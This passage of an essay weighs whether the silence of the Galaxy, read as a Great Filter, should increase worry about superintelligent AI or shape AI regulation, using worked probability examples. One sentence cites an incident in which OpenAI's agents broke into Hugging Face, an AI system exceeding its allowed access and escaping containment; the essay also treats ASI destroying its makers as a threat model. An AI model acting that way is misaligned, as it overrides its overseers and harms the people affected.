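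A made-up example shows how this can work. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that only the AI danger is real, a 25 per cent chance that only the filter is, and a 50 per cent chance that neither is. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that our way of judging dangers is sound, in which case we get a warning of each danger if it is real and not otherwise. If our way of judging is unsound, each warning has a 50 per cent chance of appearing, whether or not the danger is real.

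If we receive only the warning about AI, the chance that we face one of the dangers is 90 per cent. A sound way of judging would never produce both warnings, so if we receive both, ours must be worthless and the chance returns to 50 per cent.

The reassurance depends on the two warnings being wrong for the same reason, such as a general habit of pessimism. Suppose instead that each warning is independently nine times as likely to be given if its danger is real as if it is not. One warning then raises the chance of disaster to 83 per cent, and a second to 90. The evidence about AI comes largely from tests of AI systems, and the evidence about the filter comes from telescopes and biology, so they probably do not share many errors.

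The argument also requires the two dangers to exclude each other. They do not if the AI dies with its makers or stays quiet, the only cases in which ASI could be the Great Filter. Miller therefore offers a reason to doubt that a person should fully believe both warnings, but not a reason to worry less about AI.

### Whether the silence should change AI policy

Garrett argues that the silence is a reason for governments to regulate AI. Many people who reject his explanation of it also support regulation, so the disagreement is about whether the silence strengthens the case for regulating.

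In the worked example, the silence barely changes the total risk from AI. If ASI causes a quarter of silent ends, the total is 35 per cent before we consider the silence (5 per cent from silent ends and 30 per cent from expanding successors) and about 33 per cent afterwards. If ASI causes half of silent ends, the total rises from 40 to about 42 per cent. Neither change is large enough to alter a sensible government's decision about whether to regulate.

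Evidence from Earth is much more direct. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people learned something about whether companies can contain their own systems, and that would have been just as important if the Galaxy were full of friendly civilisations. Tests and incidents can also show which rules would help, which the silence can't do because we don't know what any other civilisation tried.

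A policy matters most where it has a chance of working. This weakens a possible defence of Garrett, that anyone who accepts SIA should think a silent end almost certain and so favour stronger action. If the risk from ASI is 10 per cent, a rule that halved it would save humanity in five cases out of 100. If ASI is the Great Filter, only about one civilisation in 72 million survives, and a rule that doubled our odds would save us in one more case out of 72 million. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that ASI is the filter should expect the rule to do about 36,000 times as much good through the 1 per cent chance that it isn't. That person should choose AI policy almost entirely on the assumption that ASI is not the filter.

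If nearly every civilisation fails, the obvious remedies, including regulation, have presumably failed too. The exception would be a measure that no other civilisation had tried. This might be a reason to do something unusual, but we can't infer from it what would be unusual, and most unusual policies are worse than ordinary ones.

The silence could also affect which dangers deserve the most attention. Under SIA, it changes our estimate of the chance of survival most for the dangers we understand least. If we know that a civilisation has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving asteroids, Olson and Ord's adjustment leaves that figure unchanged. If the chance of surviving ASI is equally likely to be 90 or 10 per cent, the adjustment lowers the average from 50 to 18 per cent. This is probably the best argument for letting the silence influence AI policy, but it requires us to accept SIA, reject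 the simulation argument and assume that the ASI would leave nothing visible.

Even for a person who rejects SIA, the worked example gives a slight reason to worry more about disasters that would destroy machines as well as people, such as a war fought with AI-controlled weapons. In the example, a silent end was at first less likely than an expanding successor AI, but it finished more likely.

Taken literally, Garrett's explanation would support never building ASI, since ASI would nearly always destroy even the civilisations that regulated it. Regulation that lets companies proceed once they meet safety standards makes sense only if careful developers have a reasonable chance of succeeding, and evidence for or against that has to come from work on AI itself.
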